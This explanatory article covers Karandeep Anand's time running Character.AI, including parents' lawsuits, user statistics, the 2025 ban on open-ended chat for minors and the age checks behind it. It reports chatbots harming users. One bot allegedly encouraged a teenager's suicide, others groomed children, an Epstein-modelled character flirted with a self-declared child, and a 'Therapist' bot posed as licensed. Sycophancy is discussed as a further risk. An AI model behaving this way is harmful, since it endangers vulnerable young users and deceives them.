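# Karandeep Anand's interviews on teen safety and strategy at Character.AI

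## Who is Karandeep Anand, and what did he take over at Character.AI?

Karandeep Anand is a technology executive who ran Character.AI, a Californian platform for talking with AI-generated characters, from June 2025 until the autumn of 2026. The company was already defending lawsuits from parents when he arrived, and during his tenure it closed its main feature, open-ended conversation with the characters, to users under 18. Anand explained that decision and his plans for the business in about a dozen interviews. He then left for Disney, and *Disney Taps AI Vet Karandeep Anand as Chief Technology Officer* (Manfredi, 2026) gave his starting date there as 2 October 2026. On 12 October, Character.AI announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had entered Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets.

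### The platform

Character.AI opened to the public as a beta in 2022, according to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*. Its basic design has changed little since. Any user can create a chatbot character that other users can find and talk to. Each character runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict the next word, so it can keep up a conversation in almost any voice. CNN noted in July 2025 that the bots' replies also include references to facial expressions and gestures, which general assistants such as ChatGPT mostly leave out.

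Users of Character.AI, the company Anand would later join, had made more than 10 million characters by May 2023. Metz (2023), in *One of the weirdest AI unicorns worth $1 billion*, reported nearly 133 million messages to a character from the video game *Genshin Impact* and 36 million to a version of Nintendo's Mario. Other characters included about a dozen versions of Elon Musk, 20 versions of Mickey Mouse, a unicorn and a piece of cheese.

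Among the app's other characters, CNN found romantic partners, language tutors and a sexualised character called "Friends hot mom". A bot called "Therapist" described itself as a licensed practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy, although a disclaimer told users that it was neither a real person nor a licensed professional. A "Psychologist" bot had already received 30 million messages by early July 2023. Stephen Ilardi, a clinical psychologist at the University of Kansas, told Metz that month that the label was worrying, because a psychologist is a professional trained in mental illness and the bot almost certainly was not. The site did display a permanent reminder at the top of the screen that everything characters say is made up.

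Three overlapping terms describe what people do on the platform. Open-ended chat is free conversation with an AI character, with no fixed story or end point. Role-play means acting out a fictional scene with a character. An AI companion is a chatbot that somebody uses as a friend, partner or confidant. Open-ended chat is a feature of the software, while role-play and companionship depend on what the user wants from it. Two people can send much the same messages to the same character through the same text box, one to move a story along and the other for company. Much of the later argument about Character.AI concerns this difference, since Anand has described the platform as a place for role-play and its critics have described it as a source of companions.

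Users create the characters, so the company does not write most of what it hosts. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says that where anyone can create a chatbot, young people may come across content that is not right for their age. A similar problem had already arisen in Britain in 2024, when people found avatars on the site that impersonated Brianna Ghey, a teenager murdered by two other teenagers the year before, and Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14. The avatars later came down, according to the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*.

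### What the founders wanted

Character.AI began as more than an entertainment business. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who met at Google, started the company in 2021. Shazeer co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. De Freitas had built Meena, the chatbot that Google later renamed LaMDA. He told Metz that the aim was to give every person a "deeply personalized, super intelligence to help them live their best lives".

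Shazeer explained the reasoning at more length in a conversation with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which had invested in the company and so was not a neutral host. The long-term goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Shazeer thought language models would get there mainly by growing, and that spending a billion dollars or more on a model, where others spent a million, would require an application valuable enough to justify the cost. Dialogue looked like such an application, since people already spend so much time talking. Google had a working system but, by his account, saw too much risk to its brand in releasing anything fun, so the two men left.

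Shazeer said he chose friends because a friend is allowed to be wrong. A company that launches an AI doctor has to be very careful about false information and will move slowly, he said, whereas "friends you can do really fast", because making things up is a feature in entertainment. He described television and books as providing imaginary friends who don't know their audience exists, spoke of billions of lonely people, and called addressing this loneliness "a cool first use case for AGI". He also thought that a product in which people talk about everything would force the company to improve the model itself, whereas a company with a narrow product is tempted to write special rules that don't carry over to other tasks.

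The argument is coherent, but it relies on users treating every character as fiction. The "Psychologist" was drawing millions of messages in the same year that investors and reporters were hearing this pitch. A user who brings a real illness to a bot with that name is not obviously like someone reading a comic book, the comparison Shazeer made when his interviewer asked about standards.

Google hired both founders in 2024 and licensed the company's language models, and the people who had set the AGI goal had left before Anand became chief executive. Chawla (2025), in *Character.AI appoints Karandeep Anand as CEO*, noted that Shazeer's return to Google had drawn federal scrutiny.

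### Anand's career

Before joining Character.AI, Anand spent 15 years at Microsoft, where he led product managers and worked on strategy for its developer tools and its cloud computing service, Azure. He then spent six years at Meta, leaving as vice president and head of business products. His group there sold advertising and messaging tools to more than 200 million businesses, according to his MWC Barcelona speaker biography, *Karandeep Anand*. He next became president and chief product officer of Brex, which provides corporate cards and software for tracking company spending, and helped launch an AI assistant there. The biography lists no earlier jobs in entertainment or child safety.

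Before Anand became CEO in June 2025, he had spent nine months as an adviser to Character.AI's board, with a key role in product strategy and user experience, according to the company announcement reproduced in People Matters' *Character.AI names Karandeep Anand as CEO*. That would mean he started in about September 2024, a month before the first parent sued. *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, by the media lawyer Peter Csathy, quotes him in May 2026 as saying he had been involved with the company for 16 to 18 months, which would put his start after that lawsuit, between November 2024 and January 2025. The company's figure is probably more accurate, as it dates from the appointment itself and Anand may well have been speaking loosely.

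Anand took over a staff of about 70. In the same announcement, the company named Dominic Perella chief legal officer and head of global affairs, a sign of how much of its work was now legal and political.

Anand introduced himself to users in a note that mostly addressed product complaints. He promised several changes within 60 days, including better memory for characters, improved search, a way to archive old characters and clearer rules about what creators may make. He also promised to make the safety filter "less overbearing", writing that the company cared deeply about safety but the app too often blocked perfectly harmless things. Regular users had been asking for this change, while the families then suing the company complained that it had blocked far too little.

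### The lawsuits and the safeguards before June 2025

Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. Her wrongful death suit alleges that he had formed an inappropriate relationship with chatbots on the platform and, according to TIME, that one of them encouraged him to end his life. In Synapse's *It takes just a few tech leaders to put their foot down* (2026), the organisers of a conference where she and Anand both spoke describe her as the first parent to bring a wrongful death case against an AI company.

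Two more families filed a joint suit in December 2024, accusing the company of supplying their children with sexual content and encouraging self-harm and violence. SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens from speaking* (2025) quotes the complaint's allegation that the chatbots had "abused" and "groomed" both children. Garcia's suit centres on an attachment that grew over time, while the families' complaint focuses more on what the bots said. A better content filter might address much of the families' complaint, but it would do less about Garcia's, because a long and intense relationship can consist of messages that are each unobjectionable.

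The safeguards that Anand inherited mostly dealt with content. On the day Garcia sued, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its bots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* (2025). By the time he gave his first interviews, CNN could list several more measures:

- a pop-up that sends users who mention self-harm or suicide to a national prevention lifeline
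- a changed AI model for users under 18, to make sensitive or suggestive material less likely
- an optional weekly email that tells parents about their teenager's activity

The model for minors came with limits on which characters they could reach and what kinds of conversation they could have. Of these measures, only the email had much to do with how long or how intensely a teenager used the service, and it was up to parents to act on it.

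A plainer weakness was that the company relied on users to give their real age. Its minimum age was 13 in the United States, but CNN reported that it did not ask new users for proof of the birthdate they entered. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 would presumably have received the adult model. The protections for teenagers therefore worked best for those who gave their real age, and nobody outside the company could say how many did.

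Character.AI also faced growing pressure outside the courts. Lawmakers had asked the company hard questions about safety, and an advocacy group had said earlier in 2025 that nobody under 18 should use AI companion apps. The company would adopt part of that position within months.

### The interviews

Anand spoke to the press from his first weeks in the job until a few months before he left it. His known interviews and stage appearances, in order, are these:

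- **3 July 2025:** CNN, on his appointment as chief executive.
- **August 2025:** WIRED, on the company's direction after its founders left.
- **17 August 2025:** the *Financial Times*, on AI friends, an interview that PYMNTS's *Character.AI CEO Envisions Future With ‘AI Friends’* summarised.
- **October 2025:** the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco, a fireside chat that TechCrunch's *AI that talks back* (2025) advertised in advance.
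- **28 October 2025:** Bloomberg, where Metz spoke to him the day before the company announced its under-18 ban.
- **October 2025:** TechCrunch, on the ban, with remarks that appear in Engadget's *Character.AI to ban teens from talking to its chatbots*.
- **October 2025:** *The New York Times*, on the ban, with a quotation in EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.
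- **October 2025:** CNBC, on the ban, with quotations in eWeek.
- **29 October 2025:** BBC News, on the day of the announcement.
- **November 2025:** TIME, for its AI newsletter, on the ban and the reasons for it.
- **February 2026:** ThePrint, an Indian news outlet.
- **February 2026:** the Synapse conclave, in conversation with its founder, Shoma Chaudhury.
- **May 2026:** Peter Csathy, in *the brAIn*, a podcast on AI and the media industry, on the turn to entertainment.

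The podcast page has no clear date, but its contents place it in May 2026. Csathy asked Anand about a lawsuit from the state of Pennsylvania, which Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) reported on 5 May, and he invited his readers to an upcoming event on 27 and 28 May. The conversation lasted an hour, far longer than a typical news interview. The setting was friendly in one respect, because Csathy's firm represents companies that bring AI into entertainment, but he did press Anand on teenagers' safety. Nearly all the October interviews accompanied a single announcement, so an explanation repeated in five outlets that week is one account from the company rather than five separate pieces of evidence.

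## What did Anand say about who uses Character.AI, for how long and for what?

Most of what the public knows about Character.AI's audience comes from three sets of figures that Anand and the company gave out in 2025:

- In August, the company put its monthly active users at 20 million. Roughly half were female and half belonged to Generation Z or Generation Alpha, according to PYMNTS' summary of Anand's *Financial Times* interview.
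- Anand said that users spent an average of 80 minutes a day chatting with characters. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compared this with 95 minutes for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram.
- In November, TIME gave the company's count of daily active users as more than 6 million, with an average of 70 to 80 minutes a day on the platform.

### Users and minutes

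Monthly active users use a service at least once in a month, and daily active users use it at least once in a day. If the August and November figures describe much the same period, the six million daily users were about 30% of the 20 million monthly users. At 75 minutes each, six million people spend a total of 7.5 million hours a day on the service.

The 75-minute average covers only people who opened the app that day. Spread over all 20 million monthly users, the same total comes to 22.5 minutes each. Frequent users count much more heavily in the daily average, because someone who opens the app twice a month adds one to the monthly count but appears in the daily figures on only two days. Averages per daily user and per monthly user can differ by a factor of three for the same app, which also affects the comparison with TikTok and YouTube. The Decoder gives no source or method for the rivals'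 numbers.

An average also doesn't show how much time the heaviest users spend on the platform. If five million people spent half an hour a day there and one million spent five hours, the average would be 75 minutes, the same as if all six million spent 75 minutes each. The first case would be far more worrying for anyone concerned about dependence. The company could presumably have published the distribution, since by August 2025 it was already notifying users who had been on the platform for more than an hour. Neither Anand's published remarks nor the company's headline figures included it.

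All of these user and time figures for Character.AI came from Anand or the company, and none of the three reports mentions an outside check. Another figure from the same period is much lower. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint against the company and its founders, cites an August 2025 *Fast Company* article as saying that users spend more than 2 billion minutes a month chatting with the bots. The daily figures imply about 13.5 billion, nearly seven times as many. Two billion minutes a month would average only about 11 minutes a day for each of the six million daily users.

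The discrepancy may be innocent. "More than 2 billion" could be an old or very cautious number, or one total could count only conversation while the other counts all time in the app. The second explanation fits poorly with Anand's 80 minutes, which The Decoder described as time spent chatting. The 7.5 million hours a day is therefore only what the company's numbers imply, and the true total could be much lower.

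Repetition has made the 20 million figure look better supported than it is. Kentucky's complaint also gives more than 20 million monthly users, but it cites a statistics website, even though the state evidently had internal company data. That data is blacked out in the public copy of the complaint. The same website is the source for the complaint's statement that over 180 million people visit Character.AI each month. That figure is nine times the number of monthly users, and it probably counts visits rather than people.

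### How many were under 18?

If half of 20 million users belonged to Generation Z or Alpha, that was about 10 million people. SiliconANGLE reported in October 2025 that the platform would lose about 10% of its 20 million users, or 2 million, because of the under-18 ban, but it named no source for the share. Both figures can be right, because PYMNTS defines the two generations as people born after 1997, the oldest of whom were 27 in August 2025. Two million minors would leave about 8 million adults aged 18 to 27. The Decoder wrote that "most" users were Generation Z or younger, which is slightly more than the half that the company gave.

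A rough calculation still gives some reason to doubt the 10%. If those 10 million young users had been spread evenly from the platform's minimum age of 13 up to 27, a third of them, about 3.3 million, would have been under 18. The reported figure may be lower because the platform appealed more to students and young workers than to schoolchildren, or because many teenagers had registered as adults. According to the Kentucky complaint, the app did nothing to check for this until late 2025.

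Anand told TIME that his six-year-old daughter was an avid user of Character.AI. She was too young for her own account, so he let her use his under supervision. The company would have recorded her activity as an adult's, a small example of how age data can mislead.

The bankruptcy of October 2026 made a second set of numbers public. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported on a notice from a coalition of state attorneys general, who cited Kentucky's complaint in describing the company's own records. The records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts created by 13 March 2025, of which more than 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. That is 9.7%, close to the 10% in the press, so the press figure may well rest on declared ages too. The states thought it likely that the company had misclassified a significant amount of minors' data as adult data. If they are right, the number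 of accounts held by minors was probably higher than 2.1 million.

These account figures became the usual way to describe the platform's size. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, an Oregon government release, said the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, with more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, gave the same numbers, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) repeated them in December. The 21 million accounts are a running US total that includes accounts abandoned years ago, while the 20 million monthly users are people active in a single month, presumably worldwide.

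The account figures cannot show what the ban did, because the company's count stops in March 2025, eight months before the ban took effect, and includes accounts whose owners have left. The later monthly figures are not much better. In October 2026, *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the bankruptcy, still gave more than 20 million monthly users and 75 minutes a day, with no date of measurement. The attorneys general also wrote of more than 20 million. If 2 million minors had left and nobody had replaced them, the total should have fallen to about 18 million.

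An unchanged total could mean that new adults had joined, or that teenagers had stayed on by claiming to be adults. The simplest explanation is that everyone was copying a number from 2025. One of the company's first court applications, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), mentions "a large and engaged user base" but gives no count. Measuring the effect of the ban would take monthly counts of active users and minutes by age group, from before and after November 2025, and an independent estimate of how many users had misstated their age.

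### Role-play and "AI friends"

In his August 2025 interview with WIRED, Anand rejected the description of Character.AI as a companion app. He argued that it was primarily a role-play app, which he regarded as fundamentally different, according to Futurism. That same month he told the *Financial Times* that "you will have AI friends". He added that they would not replace real friends, and that people would be able to apply what they learned from those conversations in their real lives.

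Taken literally, the two statements do not conflict, since one describes what a particular app is mainly for and the other is a forecast about people in general. The remark about learning also makes an AI friend sound something like a rehearsal partner, which is close to role-play. Still, a chatbot used as a friend is an AI companion in the ordinary sense, and it would be odd for the head of a chatbot company to predict AI friends for everyone but expect none on his own platform. He also had a reason to avoid the label, because campaigners were pressing that summer for a federal law to keep minors off AI companion apps, and California was considering its own restrictions, as PYMNTS noted in the same article.

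In TIME, Anand said that his daughter's daydreaming now happened "through storytelling with the character that she creates and talks to", which is role-play. He also said that she talked to the chatbot "a lot more openly" about things she would answer him hesitantly on, which sounds more like using it as a confidant. He seems to have meant both as praise.

Researchers can ask users whether they come for stories or for company. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. They also collected 4,664 chat sessions, containing 464,687 messages, from 237 of the participants. They could therefore study use through the main purpose people chose from a list, people's descriptions of their relationship with their most-used chatbot, and the chats themselves. They used language models to classify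 the descriptions and analyse the chats.

Anand was right on the first measure, as only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots. But when participants described the relationship in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Even among those who had chosen another main purpose, 46.8% did. About four in ten participants gave descriptions that fitted more than one type of use. People can evidently come for entertainment and still think of the character as a friend, so asking for their main purpose will miss much of the companionship on the platform.

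The chats are harder to interpret. Emotional and social support appeared in 80.3% of the donated sessions, romantic or intimate role-play in 68%, and role-play on risky or taboo themes in 30.7%. A scene in which one fictional character comforts another can look much like a user seeking comfort, so these figures may support Anand's critics less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companion-like exchanges are sometimes part of a story rather than a continuing relationship.

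One pair of results from the chats also looks wrong. The paper reports that 92.9% of donors had at least one companionship conversation, as did 47.8% of those who had not named companionship as their main use. Both figures could be right only if nearly nine in ten donors had named companionship, far more than the survey found. The survey answers and written descriptions are therefore safer evidence. They suggest that most adult users would agree with Anand about why they use the app, but about half describe the kind of relationship he said it was not for.

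The distinction he drew seems to matter for users' well-being, which the researchers measured with six questions on subjects such as life satisfaction and loneliness. People who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being (a regression coefficient of 0.27). At the same intensity, people who named companionship as their main purpose reported lower well-being than the rest (−0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among companionship users who used the chatbots more intensively or disclosed more about themselves, but only when companionship users were identified by their self-reported main purpose, not by their written descriptions.

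This is a correlation at one point in time, and the cause could run either way. Chatbots may displace human company, or unhappy people may be more likely to seek company from a chatbot. Participants with fewer close ties were indeed more likely to name companionship as their main use, and the study found no evidence that chatbot companionship made up for the lower well-being associated with a small social circle. Of the conversations where users disclosed most, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. If purpose matters this much, average time spent is a poor guide to risk, and a service that classed all its users as role-players would overlook the people most likely to be struggling.

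Zhang and colleagues studied only adults, so their results do not cover the users affected by the ban. The Kentucky complaint cites a 2025 survey of teenagers by Common Sense Media, an advocacy group campaigning to keep minors off companion apps, in which 12% said they used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. The survey covered AI companions in general, and teenagers on Character.AI might answer differently. Emotional or mental health support is also a narrower use than friendship, so the 12% does not measure how many teenagers treat a chatbot as a friend.

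## Why did Anand end open-ended chat for under-18s, and did he think rivals should follow?

In his first months as chief executive, Anand saw no need to remove teenagers from open-ended chat. He told CNN in July 2025 that he was confident in the safety improvements of the past year, though he added that the company could "never let the guard off". He complained that the safety filter blocked too much and wanted a model that understood context better. For example, a mention of blood in vampire fan fiction, a genre he enjoys, might trigger the filter. At the time, the app still did not verify the birthdates users entered.

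He sounded no more worried in August. In *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*, Harrison Dupré quotes him telling WIRED that chatting with a character is "very rarely" a true replacement for any human. He said users would "never start going deep" believing a character was their actual companion, because the app labels itself as role-play and entertainment. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives this little support, since about half of the adult users surveyed described their chatbot as a friend, companion or partner.

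The safeguards did badly in a test that September. Researchers from the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action (2025) used child accounts to talk to 50 characters for 50 hours and logged 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. They were looking for failures, so they would find more than an ordinary teenager would, but the result is still hard to reconcile with Anand's confidence in July.

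### The policy of 29 October 2025

On 29 October, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company would limit their chat time until then, starting at two hours a day and lowering the limit every week or so. Two hours was well above the platform's daily average, so the first limit affected only the heavier users.

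The rule also required age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or checking a user's age, from analysis of behaviour to identity documents. The company combined a model it had built itself with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. The process had three stages:

- The company's model estimated a user's age from the characters they chose, what they wrote in their chats and the accounts they had connected.
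- Someone whom the model had flagged as a minor could send a selfie to show that they were over 18.
- If the selfie did not settle the matter, they had to provide a government identity document, as PiunikaWeb explained.

The selfie and document checks apply only to users the model has flagged. A 16-year-old who gave a false birthdate and chats like an adult never reaches them. An adult who likes characters popular with teenagers, meanwhile, may have to hand over a photograph or a passport. A stricter model would catch more minors but also inconvenience more adults.

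Minors could still make images and videos and read their old chats, according to EMARKETER. They also kept a feed of short AI-generated videos, to which they could add their own characters. The main substitute for chat was Stories. YPulse's *character ai shut down open chats for teens* (2025) describes it as a choose-your-own-adventure format in which the user picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as the plot unfolds. A fixed structure leaves less room to confide in a character, and the company presumably chose it for that reason.

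The company also promised to establish and fund an AI Safety Lab, which MLex (2025) described as an independent non-profit working on safety in AI entertainment. A lab that depends on one company's money is not fully independent, and the bankruptcy a year later probably put that money in doubt.

### Why he said he did it

In November, Anand told TIME that the long-term effects of talking to chatbots "could be unhealthy" or were not fully understood. He pointed to research by the chatbot developers OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Training can cause this because the people who rate a model's replies often prefer replies that agree with them.

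Open-ended chat makes sycophancy more likely because the user chooses the direction and the model goes along with it. A teenager who keeps returning to a dark thought may have it confirmed each time. *Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warned that models prone to agreeing with users can encourage dangerous behaviour.

These are good reasons for caution, but they don't explain why he acted in October. Anthropic researchers had published work on sycophancy in 2023, and OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, before Anand took the job. TIME did not report which newer findings changed his mind after the summer.

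Anand denied that the lawsuits affected the timing, and stressed that Megan Garcia's case began before he became chief executive. But the company was still defending that case in October, so its start date is weak evidence that it didn't influence him.

The company's announcement put more emphasis on outside pressure. In the passage SiliconANGLE quoted, it cited recent news reports and questions from regulators, including how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was then examining seven chatbot companies, including Character.AI. Earlier that month, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. The day before the announcement, two senators proposed banning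 AI companions for minors.

The two accounts agree that the main worry was that chat itself might harm teenagers, even if every message is acceptable. The company's version better explains why the ban came when it did. Neither account lists the lawsuits as a reason, and Harrison Dupré noted that the announcement did not mention them or cite any internal safety research. But several states began investigating the company after the 2024 wrongful death suit, according to the attorneys general's bankruptcy notice, which Bot Mutiny reported. If regulators' questions prompted the ban, the lawsuits probably contributed to it indirectly, and Anand's denial is too strong.

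Anand told TIME he was "pretty sure at some point" the company would bring typed chat back for minors, once the technology allowed for better safeguards. A less sycophantic model might address one of his two concerns. The other was that nobody knew the long-term effects, and finding out would take years of studies following young users, however good the model.

### Why he wanted the rule to bind everyone

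Anand worried that teenagers who lost access would end up "gravitating to other platforms that are not taking this responsibility". He concluded that the government had to regulate this. He was resigned to losing some users.

The problem he described is common in competitive markets. A company that removes a popular but risky feature takes the whole loss itself, while a rival that keeps it may gain the users who leave. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others to act, even if all of them would prefer that nobody offered the feature to children.

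Whether one company's ban on open-ended chat makes teenagers safer overall depends on how much of their chat time moves to other services and how risky those services are. If the other services are twice as risky per hour as Character.AI, the ban reduces total risk only when less than half of the time moves to them. If they are equally risky, any reduction in total chat time is a gain. Anand estimated neither the share of time that would move nor the relative risk, so he identified a real danger without showing how large it is.

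Anand said in ThePrint's *AI safety can't be an afterthought. It must be built into platforms* (2026) that "someone needs to take the lead in AI safety" and that companies could not justify inaction by pointing to their competitors. One company can show its rivals that a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s is workable, but it cannot stop them from accepting the teenagers it turns away. Anand therefore described safety as a duty of both companies and governments, although he complained that AI changes faster than policy can follow.

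Anand supported the GUARD Act, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to bar minors from AI companions. He welcomed it in TIME and backed it again when he spoke to Csathy in May 2026. By then his company had already ended open-ended chat for minors, so a general ban would have affected it little and its competitors more, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

He also told Csathy that Apple's and Google's app stores should be the first line of defence in checking ages. A single check there could cover many apps, so each chatbot company would have less need to collect selfies and passports. But it would miss people who use a website instead of an app, and it would fail when a child borrows a parent's phone or, like Anand's daughter, a parent's account. It would also shift some of the cost and responsibility to two much larger companies.

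In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argued that age verification and blanket bans had been ineffective for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose preferred parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. This is a serious objection to a law covering every chatbot, but it has less force against restrictions on a service where researchers had recorded hundreds of harmful exchanges with child accounts.

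### What the critics said

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but criticised almost everything about it. She described it as typical of an industry that will "launch a product globally, break minds" and make small changes only after harming many young people. She argued in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) that the product should have been released with age limits. Anand's point that the first lawsuit preceded him fairly defends his own record up to June 2025, but it does not defend the company, which had allowed teenagers to use open-ended chat for about three years.

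Matthew Bergman, another lawyer for the families, was much warmer. He said that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen a company take responsibility this way, but that chatbot developers still had to answer for what they had already done. His praise carries some weight because he had good reason to be hostile.

Jain and Garcia both objected that the company had not explained how it would check ages. Garcia called the plan meaningless without that information, and Jain also asked how the checks would protect privacy. The company later answered part of this with the selfie and document procedure. Parents would most want to know how often the underlying model mistakes a minor for an adult, which the procedure does not show.

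Jain's broadest criticism was that the ban did not change the product's design. She argued that the features that make teenagers dependent can do the same to adults, and that the company still had the same incentives to build them. Anand's stated reasons support her, because sycophancy and unknown long-term effects are concerns for adults too. One can defend a stricter rule for minors by arguing that adults are entitled to decide for themselves whether to take more risks, but that does not make the product safer.

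The company has mostly answered concerns about adults by pointing to its disclaimers. It told Csathy in a statement that every chat carries a reminder that the character is not a real person. Anand told ThePrint that people also grow attached to characters in films and television, but he conceded that AI makes the attachment seem mutual and therefore deeper. He said this was where safety rules were needed. In August he had relied on the disclaimers to prevent such attachments, but by February he evidently thought them insufficient, at least in principle.

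Other critics worried about teenagers who were already attached to its chatbots. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought phasing out chat through falling time limits was better than an immediate cutoff but still too fast. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, he wanted the company to put distressed teenagers in touch with clinicians and teach parents to recognise dependence. Bryant (2025) wrote in *More than a Chatbot* that members of a youth council at the non-profit ConnectSafely had predicted grief, confusion and anger. The California Department of Public Health publicised mental health services before the cutoff in case it distressed teenagers, although it said experts were still assessing the likely effects.

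Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* reported that the company consulted teenagers through ConnectSafely, gave users time to download their chats and apologised to them in a letter. The company also added emotional support tools and worked with two organisations, Koko and ThroughLine, to direct users at risk to help outside the app. This help answers part of Torney's complaint, but not the objection to the pace, since the whole withdrawal still took only 27 days. A slower withdrawal, however, would have kept teenagers longer on a service that the company had decided was unsuitable for them.

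### Did the ban hold?

There is little evidence of how well the ban was enforced, and none of it comes from an independent test of the age checks. In October 2026 the attorneys general, who had investigated the company, told the bankruptcy court that users could circumvent the ban, that it applied only to people the company correctly identified as minors, and that it did not cover Stories. Anand had described a stricter system in May, when he told Csathy that users had to be "age-verified 18 and above" to chat. If the attorneys general were right, many adults, and any minors who passed for adults, were chatting without having proved their age.

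A Welsh government guide for families says that Character.AI has no age verification and that users can easily enter a false age. The guide also describes the company as still working on the ban, so its claim about age verification may predate the full rollout of the checks. A proper test would have people of known ages use new accounts for several weeks and would record how many minors the system missed and how many adults it flagged.

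The attorneys general also pointed out that the ban was voluntary and that a buyer of the company could reverse it. They wanted any buyer to restrict minors' open-ended chats and to use age checks that did not rely only on self-reported birthdates.

### What rivals did

Anand told ThePrint that Meta had followed his company's example. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reported that Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide in January 2026. But Meta was also developing a version for teenagers that would keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. Meta had its own reasons to act, since Reuters had obtained internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. It had also announced parental controls before Character.AI's ban. Anand's example may have influenced Meta, but the order of events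 alone does not show that it did.

OpenAI kept teenagers on its service and tried to make it safer for them. On 19 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which automatically applies to registered users its system detects as under 18, according to Koh (2026) in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* that most of the teen safeguards failed. Fowler (2026) described testers who posed as teenagers and discussed self-harm for up to an hour without any alert reaching the linked parent account, in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*.

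A second group, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, tested four teen accounts in October. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reported that two of the four linked parents received a warning and that the researchers judged 49 of 120 first answers harmful. OpenAI replied that the group did not apply its method consistently across AI products. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the results do not show what a typical teenager encounters, but they somewhat support Anand's fear that a teenager who leaves one chatbot may find another with weak protections.

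### Laws and lawsuits

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, says the bill would ban AI companions for minors, require all chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, and set criminal penalties for companies whose bots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. Civil liberties and privacy groups called its language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The bill then went to the full Senate to await a vote, and in June PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) still described federal action as uncertain.

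States moved faster, and California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It makes chatbots identify themselves as AI and remind minors to take breaks, prohibits exposing minors to sexual content, and requires support for suicidal users. Character.AI's policy went further by banning minors from open-ended chat, which the law allows. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were seeking wording in such laws that would exempt some of their key products. If they succeed, the rules will not apply to everyone in the way Anand wanted.

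The political argument continued after the family lawsuits ended. Character.AI agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). No jury therefore decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths and injuries in those cases.

Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, becoming the first state to sue over harm from chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state accuses the company of misleading parents and children about the service's safety, and seeks civil penalties, a permanent court order and the surrender of profits. The company said it would continue to defend its technology and its commitment to user safety, according to the public radio station WKMS (2026). The ban could limit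 future harm, but it is no defence to claims about what the company told families before November 2025.

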